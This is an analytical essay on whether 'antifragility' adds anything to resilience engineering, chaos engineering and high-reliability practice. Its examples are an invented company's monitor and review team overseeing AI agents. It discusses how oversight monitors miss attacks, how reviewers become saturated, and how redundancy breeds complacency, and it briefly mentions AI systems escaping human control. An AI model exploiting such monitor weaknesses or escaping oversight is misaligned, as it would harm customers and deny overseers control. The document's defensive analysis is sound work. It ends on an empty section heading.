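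The opposite error is to classify a system as fragile while it is learning. If the gaps are 1, 6 and 5, a new threat has appeared at the second step and the system has begun to recover by the third. The running average still rises, from 1 to 3.5 to 4, so the system counts as fragile under the definition. A team could reduce both errors by comparing the average gap in recent periods, such as this quarter and last quarter.

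The comparison environment is a further difficulty because nobody fully knows the real one. Jin and Lee therefore also allow a "best-effort" comparator, the best model that the community can build. If the company's picture of the environment already matches that model, its measured regret is close to zero, whatever dangers both omit. Because an auditor who discovers a new kind of fraud improves the comparator and sharply raises the company's measured regret, a company could look more antifragile by stopping its audits.

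Regret can also fall for reasons unrelated to stress. T counts revisions, and the definition doesn't account for how many attacks the system faced or whether it learned from them. If a supplier delivers a more capable model for the monitor, the miss rate might drop from 10% to 6% in a quarter with no attacks. Jin and Lee warn that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so developers can present a more capable model as a safer one. Researchers can rule out this explanation through experimental design. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) kept the underlying model, tools, benchmark and evaluator fixed while improving the safeguards around an AI agent based on observed failures.

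Jin and Lee's formula does not fully capture their stated aim. They criticize ordinary adversarial training and red-teaming for patching one weakness after another, and want a system that generalizes from each failure, so that new weaknesses appear less often. But a team that only patches individual weaknesses would still pass their test if its average gap fell. To capture their aim, the definition would have to require better results on held-out stressors, meaning kinds of attack the team did not use to improve the system.

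### Jin's earlier definition

A year earlier, *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) proposed a definition much closer to Taleb's. It also uses regret, here the total extra loss compared with always making the best decision for the moment. But it relates regret to variability, which measures how much the best decision changes over time. A system is antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of variability, so that each extra unit of variability adds less regret than the one before.

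Suppose regret is the square root of variability. Two periods with variabilities of 4 and 16 have regrets of 2 and 4, which average 3. Two periods that each have a variability of 10 average about 3.16. Uneven variability therefore produces less regret on average than even variability with the same mean, as in Taleb's convexity test.

However, if variability has no upper limit, regret under this definition can never fall as variability rises. Jin requires regret never to be negative, and a concave curve that starts to fall must keep falling at least as steeply, so it would eventually drop below zero. Each increase in variability can add less regret than the last, but the system doesn't benefit from it.

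Even the discount may be unachievable, because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can guarantee it when the best decision keeps changing unpredictably. Jin replies that these proofs assume the worst possible environment, whereas real ones have structure that a system could learn, such as hidden causes that recur. This reply works for weather or electricity demand but less well for oversight, where an attacker can be unpredictable on purpose. Jin also concedes that assuming smooth, predictable change may exclude the surprises that antifragility is meant for.

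Jin's earlier advice on measurement is better than the later definition from 2025, which uses a running average along a single path through time. Jin argued that watching a system along one path is not enough, and that researchers should expose it to different levels of stress in controlled experiments.

### A system that improves its own resilience

*Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports the results of a 2024 seminar in Germany, where robotics and software engineers reached a simpler definition. One working group defined antifragility as "the ability of a system to self-improve its resilience over (run)time". Another informally called it the first derivative of resilience, meaning the rate at which resilience changes.

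The second group used a hospital robot as its example and measured quality by the number of patients served per hour. Engineers could describe the robot's resilience by recording how far this number falls after a disturbance, how long it stays below an acceptable level and how long it takes to settle. To assess antifragility, they would compare two consecutive periods, each long enough to contain a meaningful number of disturbances.

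An antifragile system therefore need not be resilient, as the first group pointed out. Suppose monitor A takes 20 days to recover from a new kind of attack in the first half of the year and 15 days in the second, while monitor B takes two days in both halves. Only A is antifragile, but any sensible company would buy B. The definition also makes antifragility temporary, because a system that has become as resilient as it can be cannot improve further. A designer who wants safety should therefore set a required level of resilience and treat improvement as a way to reach it.

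By contrast, B is antifragile under Mujumdar and colleagues' definition. They call a system antifragile to a hazard if being fragile to that hazard implies that it eventually becomes robust or resilient to it. B was never fragile, so it meets this condition without improving at all. The researchers also acknowledge that they leave designers to decide how soon the improvement should come, how long it should last and whether it should extend to related hazards. In their architecture, a robot starts with some of its actions hidden from its planning software and unlocks them when a hazard makes them necessary, so its new abilities are ones its designers gave it at the start.

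Some disagreements remained after the seminar. According to Burton and colleagues, the group on safety expected risk to fall gradually but not at every step, while a group on control theory required resilience to rise steadily. The group that wrote the main definition deliberately avoided the word "learning", but another group said learning is what separates antifragility from resilience. Another group listed several things that engineers could measure: how much better the system reacts, how widely its lessons apply, how severe an event it can handle and how much effort a reaction takes. A monitor could easily improve on one of these and decline on another.

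Whether an oversight system can "self-improve" depends on whether the system includes the people who update it. If a human team updates a monitor after each miss, the monitor alone does not improve itself, but a system made up of the monitor and the team does.

### Antifragility in the vocabulary of dependable computing

Computer engineers already have a standard vocabulary for trustworthy systems, which dates mainly from the 1980s and 1990s. Its central term is dependability, the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. The vocabulary also covers threats to dependability, attributes such as reliability and safety, and means of achieving those attributes, such as fault tolerance. The threats are faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a programming mistake, puts the system into a wrong internal state, called an error, which may lead to a failure that users notice.

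*A conceptual and architectural characterization of antifragile systems* (Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin, 2024) adds a term to each branch. The new threat is a knowledge change, a change in what people understand about the system or its environment. The new attribute is antifragility, the ability to use knowledge changes to become more dependable. The new means is to deliberately provoke and exploit such changes, for example by injecting faults or running adversarial tests.

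A knowledge change is an unusual threat because nothing in the system has to change. The paper's example is a computer network whose operators assume that malware spreads only between machines of the same type. They then learn that it can also spread between different types. The network is the same as before, but their trust in it was misplaced, and they now have a reason to release a better version.

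In the formal definition, a system goes through a series of phases, each of which ends when new knowledge makes the current version unacceptable. The system is antifragile if trust in it does not fall from one phase to the next while its requirements stay the same. The fixed requirements are an advantage because a company cannot claim progress by lowering its standards. But a system also meets the definition if trust in it never changes, so one that only returns to its old standard each time would count as antifragile, although most people would call that resilience.

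A more serious problem is that the trust score comes from the engineers' own model of the system. In an illustration by Grassi and colleagues, the score combines how well a system appears to meet its requirements with the engineers' confidence in that assessment. A system that meets both of its requirements scores 0.6 if the engineers are 60% confident, while one that meets only the more important requirement scores 0.665 if they are 95% confident. The score can therefore rise because the engineers become more confident. If the invented company finds only four of its monitor's ten weekly misses and becomes confident in that figure, its trust score rises even though its customers are no safer.

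Grassi and colleagues also think that a fully antifragile system would keep learning in stable conditions by testing itself. Most of the architectures they reviewed could learn but had no way to trigger new learning. This is good advice for oversight, but it uses "antifragile" to mean something very different from gaining from disorder.

### Small doses, selection and options

Writers use antifragility in at least three more ways. One is to mean hormesis, the benefit from a small dose of something harmful, which Taleb counts among his examples. *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity* (2026), a review of work in biology, psychology and organizational studies, connects antifragility with hormesis and with personal growth after trauma. It found few empirical studies and leaves open whether antifragility is a temporary state, a lasting trait or a process.

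A system can benefit from a small dose of stress without learning from it or gaining from variation in the dose. Suppose the company plants fake harmful sessions among the real ones to keep its reviewers alert. The reviewers catch 80% of the real cases with no planted sessions, 90% with five a day and 88% with ten. Five a day helps, but alternating between none and ten averages 84%, so varying the dose lowers the catch rate. If the rate returns to 80% when the planting stops, the reviewers have learned nothing that lasts.

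Selection improves a population by removing its weakest members, even though no individual member improves. *A World of Views* (2014) argues that nobody can find every weak point of a complex system in advance, and that designers should instead look for arrangements in which local failures strengthen the whole. The company could apply selection to ten monitors, five that miss 10% of harmful sessions and five that miss 20%. Retiring the worse five would lower the average miss rate from 15% to 10%, although each remaining monitor would miss as much as before.

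Selection is harmless when it eliminates copies of software in a test, but much less attractive when it eliminates companies whose oversight failed. Their customers suffer too, and no company can sensibly plan to collapse so that others can learn from it. Attackers also benefit from selection, because attacks that a monitor stops tend to disappear, while those that get through spread. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, which Jin and Lee list among their examples of antifragility, pose the same problem for doctors.

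According to Taleb and West, the idea of antifragility began with financial derivatives, such as options, but any choice that its owner is free to ignore can work the same way. Suppose the company keeps a second monitor on standby. The main one misses 10 sessions every week, and the second misses 4 or 16, depending on that week's most common kind of attack. If staff can tell which kind of week it is and choose the better monitor, they get 4 or 10 misses, an average of 7. If the second monitor varied more, missing 0 or 20, the average would be 5.

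Here the company gains from variability, so the example also meets Taleb's formal definition, even though neither monitor learns anything. The gain depends on choosing well. If staff picked at random, the company would average 10 misses and still pay for two monitors. People who call a design antifragile because it "keeps options open" often leave out the cost of keeping those options and the skill needed to choose among them.

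### Cases that pass one test and fail another

A study of AI systems in banking shows how much the meanings can differ in practice. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) tested five ways of organizing language models to assess a bank's risks, including a single model, a team of specialists and a debate. They wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten harder versions of each by adding contradictions, extra detail, ambiguity and outdated information. An automated judge scored the answers. Average quality fell by 32% to 35% under stress in all five arrangements.

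All five nevertheless scored as "antifragility-compatible". The researchers used the judge's scores to estimate how much stress each arrangement had effectively experienced, then checked whether these estimates were more spread out than the stress they had designed. A positive result means that the responses contain structure from which a later system might learn. De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez state that it does not show improvement. The label is still easy to misread, because the final comparison does not include quality, and answers that vary more under stress could raise the score.

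The table lists this result alongside invented cases. The frozen monitor in the first row compares sessions with one another, so a large wave of similar attacks is easier to recognize than a small one, and misses level off as attacks increase. At first, the learning monitor in the second row misses as many attacks in quiet, normal and busy weeks as the monitor in the earlier convexity test did.

| Case | Meaning it satisfies | Meaning it fails |
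|---|---|---|
| A frozen monitor misses 10, 15 and 16 sessions when it faces 50, 100 and 150 attacks | Gain from variability: uneven attack numbers give 13 misses on average, against 15 for even ones | Gain from experience: the figures are the same a year later |
| A learning monitor cuts its misses in quiet, normal and busy weeks from 2, 10 and 40 to 1, 5 and 20 | Gain from experience | Gain from variability: uneven loads still add 5.5 misses a week |
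| Reviewers do best with five planted cases a day | Benefit from a small dose | Gain from variability and gain from experience |
| A company retires its five worst monitors | Selection: the average miss rate falls | Gain from experience in any single monitor |
| Staff choose each week between two unchanging monitors | Options, and gain from variability | Gain from experience in either monitor |
| A monitor cuts its recovery time from 20 days to 15 | Improvement in its own resilience | Resilience, if the company requires recovery within five days |
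| Successive robustness gaps are 10, 2 and 4 | A falling average of regret | Improvement at the latest step |
| Five arrangements of language models assess bank risks under stress | "Antifragility-compatible" spread | Better performance under stress |

The learning monitor matters most for oversight. It performs better in every kind of week than it used to, but its owners would still be wrong to tell customers that it benefits from an uneven workload.

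### Whether stating the meaning is enough

A technical term can still be useful if it has several meanings. According to Grassi and colleagues, engineers once used "reliability" both for trustworthiness in general and for the probability of uninterrupted service over a given time. They resolved the ambiguity by introducing "dependability" for the broad idea and keeping "reliability" for the narrow one. Researchers could likewise separate the meanings of antifragility by always writing "gain from variability" or "gain from experience".

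Besides the meaning, they would have to state the kind of disturbance and what a negative score means. *Stocks and Cryptocurrencies* (2020) measured antifragility by comparing changes in an asset's price with several kinds of disturbance, including changes in trading volume and in an index of market volatility, and each kind defined a different measure. A negative score in that study means that something is fragile, but in *Temporal, structural, and functional heterogeneities extend criticality and antifragility* (2022), which disturbed simulated networks of on-off switches, it means that something is antifragile.

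A usable goal for the invented company might read: "After each quarterly red-team exercise, the monitor will miss a smaller share of held-out attacks than before, at the same workload and with the same agent permissions." This identifies the system, the stressor, the measure and the comparison, so a specification can remove the ambiguity.

The ambiguity does more harm in arguments, where evidence for one meaning can be mistaken for evidence for another. In support of antifragile AI, Jin and Lee list evolving bacteria, exercised muscles, small doses of toxins, portfolios of options and early steam engines that engineers steadied by adding random vibration. In order, these are examples of selection, adaptation to load, hormesis, options and useful noise. Each effect may be real, but none is evidence that a monitor will learn from an attack. That claim needs evidence from monitors, or at least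 from other safety systems that learn in a similar way.

Gain from experience is the meaning of antifragility that best suits oversight. It lets a monitor improve until it misses almost nothing, whereas endless gains from variability are impossible because misses cannot fall below zero. But the company's rewritten goal omits the word "antifragile" and loses nothing. Grassi and colleagues recall that Algirdas Avižienis, who helped create the dependability vocabulary, argued in 2017 that "resilience" had brought computing no idea that the older terms could not already express. Anyone who uses "antifragility" to mean learning from stress has to answer the same objection.

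## What resilience engineering already says about adapting to surprise

Taleb says a resilient thing stays the same after a shock, while an antifragile thing gets better. His use of "resilient" fits the phoenix, which comes back from the fire as the same bird. Resilience engineering, the field that studies how people and organizations cope with surprises, uses "resilience" more broadly, so engineers may already have had a word for what he calls antifragility.

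Resilience engineering began in the early 2000s in response to several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview with one of the field's founders. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances", so that it keeps performing as required. A system that adjusts after a disturbance does not stay the same, so Taleb's contrast between resilience and antifragility misses at least part of what these researchers call resilience.

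### Woods's four concepts of resilience

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted the many competing definitions into four groups. Taleb's contrast fits two of them.

| Concept | Meaning | Example in the invented company | Does "stays the same" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disturbance | The monitor crashes and restarts within a minute | Yes |
| Robustness | Keeping performance steady under a known range of stressors | Spare servers let the monitor handle 15,000 sessions as quickly as 10,000 | Yes |
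| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when a surprise goes beyond normal limits | Reviewers borrow staff and change their priorities in an unexpected surge | Not during the surge, though the team may return to its old ways afterwards |
| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt as conditions keep changing | The company redesigns its oversight when agents start making payments, and can do so again after the next change | No |

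*Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post about Woods's theory, explains sustained adaptability by describing its opposite, a system that adapts to its surroundings at first but collapses when they change again. Jin and Lee want much the same adaptability from their slow loop, in which people keep revising their understanding of the threats.

Woods thinks robustness alone can make matters worse. He explains in *Resilience is a Verb* that when organizations make their systems faster, better and cheaper, average performance improves, but large collapses make up a growing share of failures. The improvements prepare the system for disturbances its designers expected, but use up the slack people need to handle any others. The invented company might tune its monitor to last year's attacks, see fewer alarms and halve its review team. An ordinary week would then cost less and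 go better, but nobody would have time to spare when a new kind of attack arrived.

AI researchers also use "resilience" in several senses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls resilience an overlooked way to reduce the risk from AI systems that escape human control. Resilience in this sense includes the ability to survive the emergency response itself, which is close to robustness. For example, if a government shut down data centres to stop an AI system, hospitals would have to manage without them. By contrast, *R²AI* (2025) proposes AI systems whose defences evolve alongside new threats, as an immune system does. It calls this "resistance and resilience", although writers on antifragility use the immune system as an example of antifragility.

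### How a review team stretches or breaks

Brittleness is a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits, and graceful extensibility is its opposite. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* starts from the facts that resources are finite and conditions keep changing. Every team therefore has a limit that events will eventually exceed. Whether the team can cope depends on how much capacity it has left compared with what current and coming events will demand. A team with no capacity left is saturated.

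Suppose the company's reviewers can check 100 alarms a day and normally receive 60, which leaves a margin of 40. They check them in the order they arrive. An alarm is most useful on the day it arrives, while someone can still stop the agent. Then a new kind of attack begins.

| Day | New alarms | Alarms waiting from earlier days | New alarms reviewed the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
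| 2 | 110 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 150 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 150 | 90 | 10 |

Between the third and fifth days, new alarms rise by only 15%, but same-day reviews fall from 90 to 10. The reviewers work as hard as before, but they spend most of the fifth day on alarms from the fourth. A manager who tracked only completed reviews would see a steady 100 a day from the second day onwards and might not notice that same-day reviews had fallen.

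No team can hold enough spare capacity for every surprise, so it needs help from neighbouring teams. In the Increment interview, Woods gives the example of a hospital emergency room after a mass-casualty accident. It can stretch its own resources for a while, but eventually it needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital and faster access to diagnostic services. The other departments have to notice that the emergency room is close to saturation and act before it gets there.

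The timing of a request for help makes a large difference. Suppose customer support and the engineers who update the monitor can each lend enough people to check 25 more alarms a day, starting the day after a request. If the head of the review team asks on the first day, when the margin has shrunk from 40 to 20, capacity rises to 150 alarms a day and every alarm gets a same-day review. If the request comes on the fourth day, only 60 of the fifth day's 150 alarms get a same-day review, because 90 older ones are ahead of them. The backlog then stays at 90 for as long as 150 new alarms arrive each day.

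People therefore have to ask for help before they have proof that they need it. Woods points to studies of anaesthesiologists who noticed early signs that a crisis had become more likely and prepared for it while it was still improbable. Early requests will sometimes be false alarms, and the neighbours who respond will lose time for their own work. The arrangement therefore depends on what Woods calls reciprocity, in which one team gives up some of its limited time now and trusts that others will do the same for it later. A company that judges each team only on its own targets discourages reciprocity.

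Reviewers can also stretch by changing their priorities. If they took the newest alarms first, they could review 100 of them on the fifth day without any help, though the older ones would go unread. They can do this only if they have the authority to change the usual order, and Woods warns that pressure to follow rules and plans takes away that initiative. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) similarly recommends that organizations using AI explicitly protect staff who slow down work to raise a safety concern.

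Running out of capacity is one of three breakdowns Woods describes. Another is working at cross-purposes. The engineers might make the monitor more sensitive to catch the new attack, which makes sense from their point of view but sends even more alarms to a saturated team. The third is getting stuck in outdated methods. Before the Columbia accident, for example, managers under pressure to keep flying discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

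A team can show graceful extensibility without gaining from experience. If the borrowed staff go home after the surge and nothing else changes, the next surge will produce the same scramble. The team would gain from experience if, for example, it adopted a rule to request help whenever its margin falls to 20, and the rule worked next time.

Researchers have begun to measure parts of this in AI systems, though not yet in oversight. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) turned three of Woods's concepts into measures for AI agents that do household tasks in a simulator, and tested ten agent designs on 400 tasks. Two designs had almost the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but one needed 4.8 times as much extra effort to recover from disruptions. The success rate alone would not have shown this difference, much as the count of completed reviews does not show the backlog.

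The researchers measure graceful extensibility by stress capacity. They raise the stress level, λ, from 0 to 1 and calculate a margin, M(λ), from how far the agent exceeds or misses its minimum requirements for progress, recovery, stability and safety. Stress capacity is the highest λ at which M(λ) is at least zero. However, the margin averages several of the agent's weakest results, so it can be positive even when the agent has failed a requirement. For example, results of 0.8 and 1.3 times the required level average 1.05. For oversight, using the single worst result would be safer, as the researchers do in a stricter check on individual tasks. They left out sustained adaptability, the concept closest to antifragility, because it is harder to observe while an agent carries out a task.

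### Hollnagel's four potentials and the study of success

Hollnagel breaks resilience down into four potentials, meaning things an organization must be able to do:

- **Respond:** the reviewers know what to do when alarms surge, and have the people and authority to do it.
- **Monitor:** they track their remaining margin as well as the number of alarms.
- **Learn:** they change their methods in the light of experience.
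- **Anticipate:** they find out that the company will launch a new agent next month and prepare for the extra alarms.

Learning is thus a standard part of resilience engineering, but the field looks for lessons in different places from most writing on antifragility. Hollnagel's article *Resilience Engineering* (2016) describes a traditional view, which he calls Safety-I, in which safety means having as few accidents, incidents and near misses as possible. On this view, accidents and successes have different causes, so people can remove the causes of accidents without affecting anything else. Hollnagel doubts that the causes are different.

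The company's reviewers might skim sessions from long-standing customers. This shortcut usually lets them keep up with their work, but it also causes them to miss an attack through a trusted customer's account. If managers investigated only the miss, they would ban the shortcut, and the reviewers would fall behind on everything else. If managers also studied ordinary days, they would know that reviewers need the shortcut to keep up, and could look for a safer way to save time.

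Hollnagel's alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many successful outcomes as possible. Hollnagel (2017) defines it as "the ability to succeed under varying conditions". *What Safety-II Isn’t* explains that Safety-II covers all outcomes, from routine work and exceptional performance to near misses and disasters, and corrects the common misreading that investigators should ignore failures.

Counting successes would be a poor way to measure AI oversight. In a normal week of 10,000 sessions, the monitor catches 90 harmful sessions and misses 10, so 99.9% of sessions end without undetected harm. If its miss rate doubled, the figure would still be 99.8%. Most sessions go well because the agents do nothing harmful, so the company can learn little about its oversight from the success rate. It would learn more by studying how reviewers recognized the most difficult of the 90 caught sessions as harmful.

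Other safety researchers dispute Hollnagel's account of the older approach, which he calls Safety-I. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that she does not recognize it from her 40 years in safety engineering. If she is right, Hollnagel compares his new idea with an unusually narrow version of traditional safety engineering, the same mistake Taleb makes with resilience.

*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) makes a different criticism. It quotes a description of resilience engineering as work "as close as possible to the boundaries of failure" and describes this as the opposite of defence-in-depth. That description does not fit Woods, who treats closeness to the boundary as the danger and wants teams to keep a margin. Working close to failure would be an alarming principle for people who oversee AI. The review team could instead follow Woods's advice and still have a second, independent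 check behind it.

### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in live software to see how the whole system handles them. It is the closest practice in this field to antifragility, because engineers seek out stress instead of waiting for it.

*What Chaos Engineering Is (and Isn't)* (Rosenthal, 2021) recounts how chaos engineering began at Netflix. In 2008 the company started moving its service to rented cloud servers, which often disappeared without warning. Its engineers built Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down servers during business hours so that staff would discover weaknesses while they were at work rather than at 3 a.m. On 24 December 2012, a failure at Amazon's cloud service left customers unable to choose and start videos. Netflix then added Chaos Kong, an exercise that simulates the loss of an entire region of servers.

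Rosenthal, who built Netflix's chaos engineering team in 2015, describes a chaos experiment in four steps. Engineers choose a measurable sign of normal behaviour. They predict that it will stay the same in both a control group and an experimental group. They introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a broken network connection, into the experimental group. Then they look for a difference between the groups, which would disprove the prediction.

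The invented company could run such an experiment on its oversight. Suppose that 95% of planted test alarms normally reach a reviewer within an hour. Engineers could cut off one of the monitor's data sources in a random tenth of sessions and check whether the figure stays at 95% in those sessions. They should first block the agents in those sessions from doing anything irreversible, in case the monitor fails. Rosenthal likewise says that breaking things is easy and that the hard part is limiting the damage.

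In *Chaos Engineering*, Rosenthal and Jones (2020) distinguish chaos engineering from antifragility. Rosenthal later explained that chaos engineering teaches people about the disorder already in a system so that they become a more resilient team, while antifragility adds disorder in the hope that the system will grow stronger.

This difference is smaller than Rosenthal suggests, because Chaos Monkey does add disorder by switching off servers that would otherwise have kept running. But he is right that the improvement comes from people, who find a weakness, understand it and repair it. If they ignore the results, switching off servers does not strengthen the software.

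Rosenthal also says that antifragility starts by looking for weaknesses, whereas resilience engineers learn more by studying what goes right. This is an odd objection from him, since he defines chaos engineering as experiments "to uncover systemic weaknesses". He adds that antifragility exists largely outside academia and peer review. By 2021 that was an exaggeration, because academic journals had published Taleb and Douady's theorems and a detailed analysis by the risk researcher Terje Aven.

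Rosenthal's objection to redundancy is more useful. Taleb recommends spare parts and reserves, but Rosenthal points out that redundancy can cause failures as well as prevent them. The space shuttle's booster joints each had two rubber seals, called O-rings. NASA knew that hot gas had damaged the primary seal on earlier flights, but it kept launching partly because there was a backup. In 1986 the seals failed on Challenger and the crew died.

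A second check on AI agents could have the same effect. Managers who know about a fault in the monitor might put off repairing it because the second check is there, and the company would then depend on one layer while believing it had two. This danger is separate from both layers missing the same sessions, so testing whether they fail independently would not reveal it. The company would also need a rule to repair known faults in either layer, even if the other is working.

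However, this objection applies to resilience as well as antifragility, because engineers pursuing either one use redundancy and can misuse it. An article on software failures in Communications of the ACM lists redundancy and fault tolerance as one of two ways to increase a system's resilience.

Other engineers combine the two ideas. Continuous Delivery's *On Antifragility in Systems and Organizational Architecture* (2013) recommends Chaos Monkey and "game days", on which staff practise handling failures, as ways to become antifragile. It says that the software and the people who build and run it are antifragile together. Rosenthal and Jones say almost the same about resilience, which they believe people create. *Towards antifragility of cloud systems* (Botros, Al-Qora’n and Al-Said Ahmad, 2024) proposes a framework that uses chaos engineering to make cloud software antifragile.

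### Whether antifragility adds anything

Aven (2015), in *The Concept of Antifragility*, argues that the idea makes an important contribution to risk analysis by drawing attention to how risk and performance change over time, and to the need for some variation, uncertainty and risk now to perform better later. But Aven compares antifragility with the practice of risk analysis, not with resilience engineering. The idea could be new to analysts who estimate the probability of known accidents and still be familiar to Woods. Woods describes internet companies that "embrace" small failures, even during important periods, to learn from them, and then hold blameless reviews to change how they work.

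Martinetti and colleagues (2018) compare resilience with antifragility in *Safety I–II, resilience and antifragility engineering*, using an accident on a mobile work platform raised about 17 metres. The operator pushed sideways with more than the 400 newtons the machine could withstand, and it toppled. They suggest that a resilient platform would sense the shift in load, reduce its capability until the force stopped, and then return to its original state. An antifragile one would record the event and rearrange its stabilizers so that it could keep working at full capability under such a force.

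Martinetti and colleagues see learning as the essential difference between the antifragile platform and the resilient one. But Hollnagel had already made learning one of the four potentials of resilience, and Martinetti and colleagues cite Woods's four concepts, which include sustained adaptability. Their resilient platform shows only part of what the field means by resilience. Their comparison is also a design exercise, so it provides no evidence that a platform would improve by learning. They acknowledge that many machines cannot change their structure and that the cost may be too high.

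In *Beyond resilience*, an opinion piece, the risk consultant Hillson (2023) supports antifragility but concedes that people had made little progress in finding practical ways to implement it more than ten years after Taleb proposed it. Hillson uses metaphors from outside business to suggest four types of antifragility for organizations: innate, adaptive, emergent and "rheopectic", after fluids that thicken when stirred. These may give managers ideas, but they are not evidence that an organization has become antifragile.

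Critics who consider antifragility a new name for adaptive capacity are therefore right about most of the advice that comes with it. Resilience engineers already recommend that people prepare for surprises, practise on small failures and revise their methods, and they explain how in more detail. They also say that a team must have the capacity to adapt before the shock arrives, which the slogan "gets better from shocks" can obscure. The review team, for example, could not have recruited and trained new reviewers on the fourth day of the surge.

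Antifragility still goes beyond resilience engineering in requiring that stress cause a net gain. A review team that handles every surge well can be resilient even if it is no better after the tenth surge than after the first. To be antifragile, the team must improve because of the surges, and the improvement must outweigh the harm they did.

This claim is hard to satisfy. In the surge above, 280 alarms missed their same-day review. If one in 40 of those delays let an agent finish something harmful, the surge led to seven harmful sessions for customers. Suppose the team then adopts its rule about requesting help early, and the rule prevents one harmful session a week. After seven weeks, the rule has prevented as many harmful sessions as the surge caused, and the company gains from then on, provided it would not have adopted the rule anyway. But if a one-day drill with fake alarms would have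 led to the same rule, the company could have had the whole benefit without the harmful sessions.

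## How high-reliability organizations learn without being allowed to fail

Some organizations have to learn almost entirely from drills. Air traffic controllers, for example, cannot use collisions to find out how close airliners can safely fly. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) write in *Managing the Unexpected* that people in such work often cannot learn by trial and error because they would not get another try after the first error.

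High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte (a political scientist), Karlene Roberts (a psychologist) and Gene Rochlin (a physicist) began studying them in 1984. They looked at a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Most earlier studies had concluded that such organizations would eventually fail spectacularly, and the group wanted to know why these so rarely did.

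### What the researchers saw on aircraft carriers

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific. Jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The crew is young, and nearly all of it changes every 40 months.

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier hooks a cable, and an engine below deck brings it to a stop. For each landing, sailors must set four of these engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the radio and react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which took about a million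 settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations if they see a danger. Officers may later criticize the decision, but they do not punish sailors for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate those who were right.

Carrier crews practise constantly. Before each deployment they go through a training period called a workup, handling single aircraft for weeks and then gradually increasing the number. When the Navy shortened one workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. It managed, but the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher. That is their impression of one ship, though it fits their view that safety depends on continual practice.

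The crews also inherited lessons from people who had failed. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors", because they mostly forbid actions that have ended badly. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, so fewer flights may explain part of the fall, and the Navy also introduced better decks and landing aids. Even so, the carriers' good record followed decades of trial and error and many lost aircraft. The Soviet Navy was then fitting out a large carrier with no experience of running one, and Rochlin and colleagues expected it to lose lives while it learned.

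Teams that oversee AI agents have no comparable book and could easily fail to write one. Even the Navy lost information about its near misses because it did not record wrong engine settings that somebody corrected in time.

### Five principles and an escaped fire

Weick and Sutcliffe condensed research on these organizations into five principles, which they illustrate with a failure at Cerro Grande, New Mexico. In May 2000, a crew there lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of vegetation that could have fueled a larger one later. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused $1 billion of damage.

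| Principle | What happened at Cerro Grande | What an AI oversight team would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure: treat any lapse as a possible symptom of wider trouble | Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, but the crew went ahead | Investigate a harmful session that the monitor caught at the last second as seriously as one it missed |
| Reluctance to simplify: look for what a summary leaves out | The leader rated the fire on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, so it looked easier than it was | Read individual sessions as well as the miss rate, and ask how a familiar-looking attack differs from the last one |
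| Sensitivity to operations: know what is happening on the front line | The dispatch office would not release a fresh crew until the fire had escaped, though the crew needed help to stop it escaping | Know how many alarms are waiting and how tired the reviewers are, and let them report problems without fear |
| Commitment to resilience: contain errors and recover from them | The remaining firefighters had worked for almost 30 hours when relief arrived | Keep rested reviewers in reserve and practise undoing the damage an agent might cause |
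| Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | At 3 a.m. a dispatcher put off the leader's request for 20 firefighters until a supervisor came in at 7 | Let the reviewer on duty at 3 a.m. pause an agent without waking a manager |

The fire illustrates the principles but does not test them. Weick and Sutcliffe knew how the fire ended when they decided which warnings mattered. Crews whose fires stayed under control may also have had tired firefighters and slow dispatchers. The official inquiry found that the judgments at Cerro Grande were not unreasonable given what people knew before the burn. Applying a principle can also backfire. Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that some firefighters trusted a famous expert on the scene so much that they discounted what they saw themselves.

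*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a blog post by a reader who wondered whether the advice would suit AI research, points to a larger gap in the book, which recommends changes to an organization's culture without reporting that anyone tried them and that they worked. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) adds that researchers in this field have oversimplified the processes that undermine their recommendations.

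The fire also shows a danger in using small shocks to prevent large ones, because the crew lit it to make a disaster less likely and it caused one instead. A red-team exercise on a live payment system could go wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to run the exercise on an isolated copy.

### Wildavsky's case for small errors

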